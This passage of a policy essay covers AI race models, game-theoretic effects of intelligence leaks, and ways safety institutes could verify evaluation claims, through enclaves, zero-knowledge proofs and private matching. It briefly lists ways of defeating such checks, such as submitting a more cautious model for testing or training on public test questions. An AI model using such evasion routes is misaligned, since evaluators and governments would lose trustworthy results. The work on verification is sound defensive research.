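The most useful question about AI is therefore how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to think a race decisive when they see fast, predictable progress. AI increasingly fits that description, judging by how quickly models' hacking ability has grown. But developers release new models every few months, and whoever loses one round can compete in the next. In the race model, a small prize counts as a form of low enmity because losing then does little harm. So knowing who will win the next release seems fairly harmless, but knowing who will first build a system that gives its owner a lasting military advantage would be much more dangerous.

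Enmity between Network members is also presumably low. Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that the United States would have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Members can probably know more about one another safely than the United States and China can. But low enmity does not make a close race safe. In a very decisive race with the gap at 0.1 and enmity at 0.5, the leader still accepts an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

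Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. States then take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This version fits AI better than the basic model, since a company that is behind can also release something dangerous.

### What governments did with the news

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would think they could not win the race and give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. On this reading, honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

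The launch of Sputnik shows the opposite danger. Before October 1957 each country knew the other had a satellite programme, but Eisenhower underestimated Soviet progress and gave the American programme low priority. After the launch he sped it up, and the United States put its own satellite into orbit less than four months later. The news that the two countries were close started the space race.

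South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and no rival responded by building its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as a case where secrecy prevented a race, but the evidence is thin because it is hard to name a neighbour that could have competed. As a case where public knowledge prevented a race, they cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries such as Argentina and Brazil have not built weapons although they have the technical ability. These countries know how far ahead the nuclear powers are, but the treaty also offers them civilian technology, and they would risk retaliation if they broke it.

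Two cases suggest that countries speed up when they fear they are behind more than they slow down when they learn they are ahead. The United States learned in 1961 that it was well ahead in missiles, yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail. But Emery-Xu and colleagues note, citing the former American war planner Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war. In the models, teams adjust their safety immediately to what they learn, but real programmes acquire budgets, and supporters who want them to continue. An institute could tell a government that it was comfortably ahead, and the government might still not slow down.

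Spies may also change the gap they report on by stealing technology. Soviet agents in the atomic project passed on bomb designs as well as news of American progress. If a theft in the two-team example narrowed the gap from 1 to 0.2 and both teams knew it, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 80 per cent. Sharing an elicitation method could also narrow the gap and raise the risk, though by less.

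### How a small leak can force cooperation

Matsui's *Information leakage forces cooperation* (1989) describes a setting in which leaks help. Two players repeat the same game forever. Before they start, each writes a plan that specifies what it will do in every round for anything the other might have done by then. There is a small chance that a player will get to read the other's whole plan and rewrite its own before play begins.

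Matsui proved that the players must cooperate if this chance is small enough. More exactly, every stable pair of plans has a Pareto-efficient result, meaning no other result would make one player better off without making the other worse off. Stable here means a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which neither player would want to depart from its plan at any point in the game, even after unexpected moves.

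This is a strong result because repeated games normally have many equilibria, some of them bad. Suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year if both develop AI carefully and 1 point if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Careful development can be stable if each country threatens to cut corners once the other does. But cutting corners every year is also stable, because neither country gains by becoming careful on its own.

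A small chance of a leak removes the bad equilibrium. One country can add a secret clause to its plan saying that if the other makes a certain odd series of opening moves, it will be careful for as long as the other is. A partner that has not read the plan never makes those moves, so the clause has no effect. A partner that has read it makes the moves, because it can then earn 3 points a year instead of 1. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 100, the clause is worth about 0.02 points a year to the country that wrote it. Even that small gain means a plan without the clause is no longer the best one available. The same reasoning applies to any result that both players could improve on.

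The leak therefore lets a country offer to cooperate without looking weak to a partner that hasn't read the offer. The probability of a leak has to be small because players who expected leaks could write their plans to influence the reader, for example by committing to a threat that the reader would have to give in to.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) found a related effect in a game played only once. Each of two companies decides whether to sue the other. Suing always brings a small reward, r, and being sued brings a much larger penalty, p. There is a chance, ε, that a company's decision to sue leaks before either acts, and the company believes that the other would then sue too. Neither sues if p × ε is greater than r. With a reward of 1, a penalty of 200 and a 1 per cent chance of a leak, a company that decides to sue expects to gain 1 from suing and lose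 2 from being sued in response. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might likewise both benefit from spying on each other.

### Where states and developers differ from Matsui's players

Matsui's theorem covers two players, but many governments and companies compete in AI. If Britain and Canada read each other's plans and agreed to be careful, a third developer could still win the race by taking risks, so their agreement would benefit them less.

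Intelligence is also rarely perfect. Fan, Jun and Wolfstetter (2019), in *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals' Play under Incomplete Information*, studied a firm that spies on a competitor's price. If both firms know each other's costs, even a tiny error in the spy's reports makes them useless, because the spying firm can already work out what the other should charge and assumes any difference is the spy's mistake. The reports become valuable again when costs are secret, which is closer to AI, where outsiders can't work out what a developer will do. But Fan and colleagues also consider a spy who works for the other side and passes on false reports, and a government could mislead a partner's spies in the same way.

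Noisy reports cause a further problem when only one side sees them. If everyone trusts a partner to keep its word, a report that it has skipped a safety test looks like an error, and nobody acts on it. The partner then has less reason to keep its word. A government that believes the report and wants others to act on it faces the disclosure dilemma.

Matsui also assumed that a leak reveals the whole plan. A spy usually sees only part of it, and states can hide the rest. The Soviet Union, for example, ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities that most maps did not show. A spy in a safety institute would see the models a developer had submitted for testing, but might learn nothing about another model it was training. Where testing is voluntary, a government's plan is also weak evidence of what its companies will do.

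Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that the risk of being spied on can also lead a target to disguise its plans. In their model, the target gradually becomes less suspicious and more truthful while a spy listens without acting, which makes it more tempting for the spy to act. Once the spy acts boldly, the target learns it is being spied on. A government that learned through spying that a partner had broken a promise would face the same choice between using the information and keeping its source.

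The last difference is the size of the stakes. Matsui's players can always respond in a later round, but if the first country to build some future AI system gained a permanent advantage, a threat to stop cooperating would come too late. Halpern and Pass's argument needs only one round, but in their example the partner learns of the decision early enough to change its own. For AI, this means finding out before a model is finished that its developer is skipping tests.

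### Promises and narrow leads

The race models and Matsui's theorem reach opposite conclusions because teams in a race learn how capable their rivals are, while Matsui's players learn what their partner intends to do. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, and that keeping capabilities secret could hinder the trust such agreements need.

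Their model can show what an agreement would be worth. In a public race with enmity at 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The leader's expected value is 0.4 and the weaker team's is 0.2. If both teams kept a promise of complete safety, the leader would get 1 and the weaker team 0.5.

The weaker team would be tempted to cheat, because secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8 could win it the race and would raise its expected value from 0.5 to almost 0.8. If the leader discovered this in time and went back to racing, the weaker team would be left with 0.2, so cheating would benefit it only if the chance of discovery were less than one half. The promise would therefore help both teams only with fairly reliable monitoring. The 1 per cent chance that was enough for Halpern and Pass's companies would not be enough here,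 because the penalty for being caught is only twice as large as the gain from cheating.

The weaker team must also know that it might be caught. Baker's secret checks can reassure the state that makes them, but they deter a partner only if it suspects they are happening. Checks that both sides have agreed on deter cheating from the start and don't require either side to steal anything.

Knowing whether partners keep their promises is reassuring only if they have made some, and Network members have made few. They could start by committing to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Evidence that a member had kept this commitment would give its partners one less reason to cut corners. If the evidence showed that it had broken the commitment, its partners would at least know what to demand.

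Estimates of how many weeks separate two leading developers are the most dangerous kind of knowledge about progress. An ally that is far behind could see such an estimate without much temptation to take risks, because it has little chance of catching up. Most countries do not try to catch up with the nuclear powers for the same reason. A developer with a good chance of overtaking the leader is more likely to cut its tests short. The estimate could reach such a developer through any member with weak security, even if no member intended to race.

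Letting rivals know that one is far ahead could make AI development safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest identifying countries that cannot win and offering them technology or payments to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a pact in which the weaker competitor gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether such a pact can hold depends on the size of the gap, so both sides need some idea of it before they negotiate.

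Evidence that a developer is meeting its safety commitments can also reveal its progress. A developer that proves it has finished its safety tests also reveals that it is nearly ready to launch, and a competitor a month behind might shorten its own tests to catch up. To avoid this, an institute could confirm on a fixed date each quarter that its country's developers had met their commitments, without saying which models it had tested or when. Partners would hear about a broken commitment up to three months late, so the institute would still need to report serious breaches at once.

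## How members can check claims without revealing secrets

When an institute reports that its country's developers have met their safety commitments, its partners must decide whether to believe it. Checking the claim usually means seeing the evidence, which in AI testing is often secret. Researchers have developed ways to check claims while hiding much of the evidence. The most advanced method, testing a model inside a protected processor, worked on a commercial model in 2026, with Singapore's institute among the testers. These methods can show that a reported result is true, but they do much less to reveal results that an institute has withheld.

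### Why an ally's word may not be enough

In the spring of 1941 Britain badly needed American help against Germany, and President Roosevelt had recently gone back on promises to escort British ships. Churchill authorised his intelligence agencies to give the Americans a forged Nazi letter and a forged map outlining a planned invasion of Central and South America. Roosevelt told the public about the "secret map" in a speech asking Congress to repeal the Neutrality Act, and his government made a military cooperation agreement with Bolivia based on the false intelligence.

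Danielle Lupton, a political scientist, studied the affair in British and American archives with Jonathan Brown and Alex Farrington. According to Colgate University, where Lupton worked, they think the Americans believed the forgeries partly because officials on the two sides had become friends. British intelligence was also stronger than American intelligence, so the Americans could not check the documents. The fraud was discovered only many years later. Nobody can tell how much it mattered, because Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war that December. Lupton thinks the broken American promises pushed Churchill towards deceit. A government that lost promised access to a partner's models might also be tempted to deceive that partner.

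The Network's institutes also lend each other staff, and a few know far more than the rest. Kenya's institute, for example, cannot check a British claim about an unreleased American model. Even without forging anything, an institute could mislead its partners by reporting selectively.

### Repeating the test

In the simplest check, which needs no new technology, one institute sends another its tasks, its settings and the exact version of the model. The second institute runs the test on its own machines and compares the scores. The British and American institutes did something close to this when they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

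Similar scores are evidence that the first institute did not invent its result, and the evidence is stronger when both institutes make more attempts. Suppose the first reported that a model succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts. Because models answer differently each time, an honest second institute could easily get anything from 61 to 85. With 1,000 attempts each, the range would shrink to about 69 to 77 per cent. An institute could therefore exaggerate its score on a small test by ten points with little risk of being caught.

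The second institute also needs access to the model, and it receives the whole test, including any elicitation method. Institutes have good reason to share their tests and methods with only a few partners.

A partner could still check a good deal by reading only a sample of the transcripts. The first institute would begin by sending only a hash of each transcript, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The partner would then pick some transcripts at random and ask to read them. The hashes would reveal whether the first institute had swapped in better ones. If one in ten of 1,000 transcripts wrongly recorded a success, a partner that read 20 of them, or 2 per cent, would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. But even one transcript can contain a working attack, so this method suits tests in which no single transcript reveals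 much sensitive information.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a computation while hiding its data from the machine's operator. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages so that anyone can verify they came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. On request, the chip produces an attestation, a signed list of hashes of all the software it has loaded. Users send their data only if every hash matches the one they expect.

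This protects a customer from a dishonest cloud company. In an AI test, the developer and the tester also need protection from each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that uses PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
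2. Both ask the enclave for an attestation and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each supplies a mock version of its model or its questions for the other to practise on.
4. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The tester uploads the questions and the code for marking the answers.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, provided the software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
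6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the small trial, which used no real secrets, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's questions. The trial took 28 minutes. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took just over one minute, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving the computation. The outside researcher could see the model's whole internal structure, which a company would want to hide.

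On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind with real secrets on both sides, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Both tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters Google keeps private. In one, the non-profit AVERI used questions that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. In the other, Singapore's institute tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The testers did not see the parameters, and Google did not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The Singapore test is the closest public example of one Network member testing a foreign company's closed model without revealing its questions.

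Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection had gaps. Google could not rebuild the model's code from open components in time, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system but could not reproduce the exact version that ran. A Google service also signed and verified the attestation, so Google supplied part of the check on the computer as well as the computer itself and the model.

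Even a perfect enclave would reveal some information. In the AVERI test, staff read the model's answers, so a tester who worked for an intelligence service would learn any dangerous advice the model gave. The enclave could release only a score, but the partners would then have to trust automatic marking. An attestation also cannot show that the company sells the model it submitted, because the developer could upload a more cautious version for the test. To rule this out, the enclave would need to record a hash of the parameters, and somebody would have to confirm that the model customers use has the same hash.

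Model size is a further obstacle. The 2026 tests ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models need many. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between processors could leak information about a model. The American institute's parent agency, NIST, has also agreed to work with OpenMined on tests that keep data private, so three members have now tried or planned to use the same software.

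### The warhead protocol

An enclave works only if the chip can be trusted. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else, doesn't need that assumption. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston give one of the clearest illustrations, from nuclear arms control, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

Suppose a country, the host, promises to dismantle a warhead. Inspectors want to confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead, but a measurement precise enough to prove it would also reveal the design. Earlier schemes passed the measurement through an electronic box that showed only a green or red light. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that the inspector could siphon off the data from such a box, and the host could rig the light.

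Glaser and his co-authors avoid measuring the secret. Imagine that inspectors fire 100 neutrons at a real warhead and 60 pass through to a detector. The host knows this number and has secretly preloaded the detector with 40 counts, so it shows 100. Both sides agreed on that total beforehand, and an empty detector would show the same total with nothing in the way, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead. If the host offers a fake that lets 80 neutrons through, the detector shows 120 instead of 100.

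A dishonest host could preload a second detector with 20 so that the fake passes. To prevent this, the inspector has a genuine warhead for comparison and decides which detector goes with which object only after the host has prepared the detectors.

| Inspector's choice | Real warhead | Fake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing the host hoped for | 60 + 40 = 100 | 80 + 20 = 100 | The host gets away with it |
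| The other pairing | 60 + 20 = 80 | 80 + 40 = 120 | The inspector catches the host |

A cheating host escapes detection half the time in one round and about 3 per cent of the time after five. A host caught cheating also reveals a secret that an honest host would not, because the inspector can see that the two objects differ by 20 neutrons.

Real counts vary by chance, and that variation could reveal information. The host therefore also uses neutrons to preload the detectors, so both parts of the total vary at random. The sum of 60 and 40 then varies around 100 exactly as a single count of 100 would, typically by about 10 either way.

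In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. They used seven detectors that record neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so there were no electronics for a spy to tamper with. The test accepted a matching object and clearly rejected three of four fakes. The fourth fake, which had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to distinguish, because a matching object would give the same result by chance in about one test in 77. The team advised using a stricter threshold or repeating the test to detect differences that small.

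They also calculated the odds for a host that puts nine fakes beside one real warhead. The inspector has a 1 in 10 chance of giving the only honest detector to the real warhead, in which case the host escapes detection. If a mismatched object still passes 10 per cent of the time, the host also escapes in a tenth of the remaining 90 per cent of cases, which raises its total chance to 19 per cent.

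The protocol shows only that objects match, so every object a host declares could be an identical empty container, as Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*. Inspectors need one warhead that they already know is real, which Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) calls the "golden warhead". As an alternative, the article suggests comparing many objects, including some that the inspector picks from deployed missiles. A country is unlikely to put fakes on all its missiles.

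AI testers can make cheating risky in the same way warhead inspectors do, by letting a partner choose its questions, or the transcripts it wants to read, after an institute has committed itself. But warhead inspectors ask whether two objects are the same, and comparing hashes answers that at once for software. Safety institutes want to know what a model can do, and they have no reference model to compare it with. The score also depends on how hard the testers try, whereas a warhead stops the same share of neutrons whoever measures it. An institute could truthfully report a low score after a half-hearted test, and a zero-knowledge proof of that score would still be valid.

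### Proving a score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to test results. A zkSNARK is a short proof that one party produces once and anyone can check. The developer commits to a fixed set of private parameters, in effect by publishing a hash of them, and runs the model on a public set of questions. It then converts the calculation into a long list of equations and produces a proof that the committed parameters gave those answers. A partner can check the proof without seeing the parameters or running the model.

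A zkSNARK suits a network of ten better than the warhead protocol does, because every member can check it for itself. Marleau and colleagues noted that a classic zero-knowledge proof convinces only the person who asks the questions, because that person could have made up the record of the exchange. Britain might be satisfied but unable to convince Kenya.

South and colleagues proved models' scores on public questions, so a developer could train its model on those questions beforehand and produce a valid proof of a misleading score. Such proofs also usually reveal the model's general structure. They cannot show that customers get the same model unless the developer also attaches proofs to its everyday answers.

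The main obstacle has been the amount of computing that zero-knowledge proofs require. In 2015 Marleau and colleagues wrote that proving knowledge of a message with a particular hash could take hours or days of computing, and running a language model takes vastly more arithmetic than computing a hash. Since then researchers have designed faster methods for language models and even for training, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) lists many of them. Institutes could start with simpler claims. For example, an institute that had cryptographically committed to the results of 1,000 attempts could prove that 730 succeeded without revealing which ones. Proving a simple count takes far less computing than proving the model's computations.

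### Finding out which results two institutes share

Two institutes may each have a list of software flaws that models have found, and want to know which flaws appear on both. If the flaws have standard identifiers, the institutes can use private matching to find the shared ones without revealing the rest of their lists.

In an example with small numbers, both institutes keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Britain chooses the secret number 3, and Canada chooses 5. Both have found the same flaw, whose identifier becomes 4, and only Canada has found a second flaw, whose identifier becomes 9.

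- Britain raises 4 to the power of 3, which leaves 18, and sends that to Canada. Canada raises 18 to the power of 5, which leaves 3, and sends the result back.
- Canada raises its own numbers to the power of 5, which turns 4 into 12 and 9 into 8, and sends both. Britain raises them to the power of 3, which turns 12 into 3 and 8 into 6.

Britain now sees a 3 from its own list and a 3 from Canada's, so both countries have found that flaw. Canada's 6 matches nothing, so Britain learns only that Canada has found another flaw. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so neither side can work backwards from the disguised numbers to the secret ones.

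The method reveals the length of each list as well as the matches. More seriously, a member can fill its list with guesses. If its intelligence service was exploiting a flaw, the member could add that flaw to its list to find out whether Britain had found it too. Partners could limit the length of lists and demand evidence that the other side had found each matching flaw. Free-text descriptions, such as how a model helped with a weapon, are harder to match because two institutes will word them differently.

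An enclave could compare lists too. Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. They send their bank balances to an enclave running a program both have read. The program outputs the answer and deletes everything.

No public account seems to describe two safety institutes using private matching, but the British government has tried something similar with other data. Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot in which an enclave added up counts from two sites so that neither saw the other's figures. The enclave also added random noise, usually about one unit, to each total and hid any result below 5. The noise ensured that adding or removing one person could change the probability of any published total by a factor of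 at most 2.7. These protections would suit a count of thousands of transcripts, but they would not suit a count of how many of the Network's ten members had found a problem, because most answers would be below 5 and an error of one would matter.

### Proposals for verifying agreements on AI

Most recent research concerns bigger promises than any the Network has made. An agreement might limit the computing power a developer uses to train a model, or require certain tests before a large-scale launch. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how states could check compliance with such rules. Its lead author, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND, is not the Baker who defended espionage in 2003.

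They divide the task into checking what a country declares and looking for what it does not. For declared work, a verifier needs to confirm which model, data and code a developer used, and then that they have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, it needs to account for the use of every known data centre and to search for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks:

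- Security features built into AI chips could log what the chips do.
- Devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with the declared work.
- Sensors such as power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.
- Whistleblower programmes could let staff report violations in confidence.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies could collect evidence on their own.

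They think each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed. The three layers that depend on people could offer some assurance soon, while states could probably get around the technical ones until research advances. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after ranking 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility. The mechanisms most useful for a treaty, such as meters built into chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

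The inclusion of intelligence agencies gives some support to the view that spying makes agreements possible, but Baker and colleagues note that spying is more adversarial and harder for third parties to check. A device that several countries had inspected would give third parties better evidence than an intercepted email.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce limits on computing power, leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. These could determine whether allies accept such checks, since a government may refuse to have foreign instruments in its companies' data centres however well they work. For promises that members might make first, such as testing a model before launch, an enclave or a second tester would be less intrusive than those instruments.

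### When a member can tamper with the tools

A government that can spy on its partners may also be able to tamper with the tools used to check its own claims, as Crypto AG's owners tampered with its cipher machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. That assumption seems excessive for allies comparing test scores, but not for a government protecting a lead in AI.

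Of these methods, enclaves are the most exposed to spying. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break one, and that customers can reasonably think this unlikely. But Google and the enclave chipmakers Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so the US government could put pressure on all of them. Trask and colleagues also point out that a cloud company cannot single out a victim, because the chip's secret software is identical for every user. That would not stop a government that wanted to read everybody's data.

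In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston distinguish between assuring the host that an inspection tool does not leak the host's secrets and assuring the inspector that it works as designed. Any inspection tool has to do both, which is hard because the tool usually stays with the host, who has time to alter it.

Publishing a program's source code helps members check it, provided that anyone who builds the program gets an identical copy. One honest member can then expose a substitution by building the program and finding that the hashes don't match. Publishing a chip design helps less, because buyers also need to know that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues list scanning a finished chip and comparing it with its design as an unsolved problem.

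Random selection gives some protection without perfect inspection. In the 2012 version of Glaser and colleagues' warhead protocol, the host prepares ten pairs of buckets and the inspector opens nine. A host who rigged one pair succeeds only if the inspector leaves it closed, a 1 in 10 chance. Partners could likewise order ten identical testing machines, take nine apart and use the last, but this works only if they can recognise a rigged machine when they open it.

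Countries can also build or choose the tools together. Under the Open Skies Treaty, the country being observed could inspect the foreign aircraft before a flight or provide its own, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in verifying limits on nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure the blasts. The United States wanted to use Corrtex, which tracks the shock wave near the explosion, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

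The United States and the Soviet Union settled the argument by experiment. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk in September, and let the other's scientists measure it. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, both teams brought their own equipment to both sites. They also worried about spying, since a US National Archives list of the experiment's documents includes joint "Anti-Intrusiveness Measures". The White House said afterwards, in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), that the tests had shown Corrtex to be effective and non-intrusive. The White House had hoped for that result, so its statement is weak evidence about the instrument. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, which is better evidence.

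The experiment came after relations had begun to thaw, so it probably did not create the will to cooperate. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Network members could hold a similar trial of an enclave. Each would bring its own software for checking attestations and try to steal a dummy model from the others.

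Another approach doesn't require chips that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, in a way the owner cannot falsify. The records would show how the owner used the chips, but a verifier would still need other methods to decide whether that use broke a rule.

Inspectors can be spies too, as UNSCOM found in Iraq. An enclave limits what a disloyal tester can learn, because the tester never holds the model. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests a further safeguard in case a measurement exposes secrets. Someone photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped. The host checks in private that the detectors show no secrets, and the inspector then reads them and compares them with the photographs. In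 an AI test, the enclave could send the partner a hash of the results while the developer checked them for trade secrets. The developer could refuse to release the results, but could not alter them without the partner noticing.

Since each method can fail, partners should use several that do not share a weak point.

| Method | What the partner still has to trust | How a member could cheat | A spare method that could catch it |
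|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat test | That both testers had the same model | Supply a more cautious version to the second tester | Compare hashes of the model, where the owner allows it |
| Enclave test | The chip maker, the cloud company and any code it cannot inspect | Weaken the chip or steal its signing secrets | Repeat the test on another maker's chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof software and the choice of questions | Train the model on the questions | Test again with fresh questions |
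| Private matching | That the other list is honest | Add guesses to the list | Ask for evidence of each match |

If a member had a 30 per cent chance of defeating each of three unrelated methods, it would have less than a 3 per cent chance of defeating all three. If all three ran on the same maker's chips, one weakened chip could defeat them together, and the chance would stay close to 30 per cent. Using chips from several American companies is safer, but Washington could still pressure all of those companies. An enclave test is therefore best paired with a check that does not depend on special chips, such as a repeat test by a second institute.

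### Results that an institute never reports

All these methods check claims, so partners can't use them on an institute that makes none. Arms control has the same problem. Glaser and Goldston distinguish between whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete, meaning that the country has not hidden other warheads. They call completeness very important but leave it out of their project.

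Members could make withheld results easier to notice by registering tests in advance. Before each test, an institute would write down the model, the subject and the date, and send its partners a hash of the note. After an agreed delay, it would reveal the note, along with the result or a reason for withholding it. If it never did, its partners would know that something was missing. Partners might infer from a sudden burst of hashes that a launch was near, so institutes could send the same number every month, including some dummies that they would later identify.

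An institute could still run a test without registering it, and partners would then depend on staff who knew about the test to report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say the programmes' effect depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal those people are. The Network could give staff a confidential way to report an unregistered test to someone outside their own government, though using it might break secrecy laws in many countries.
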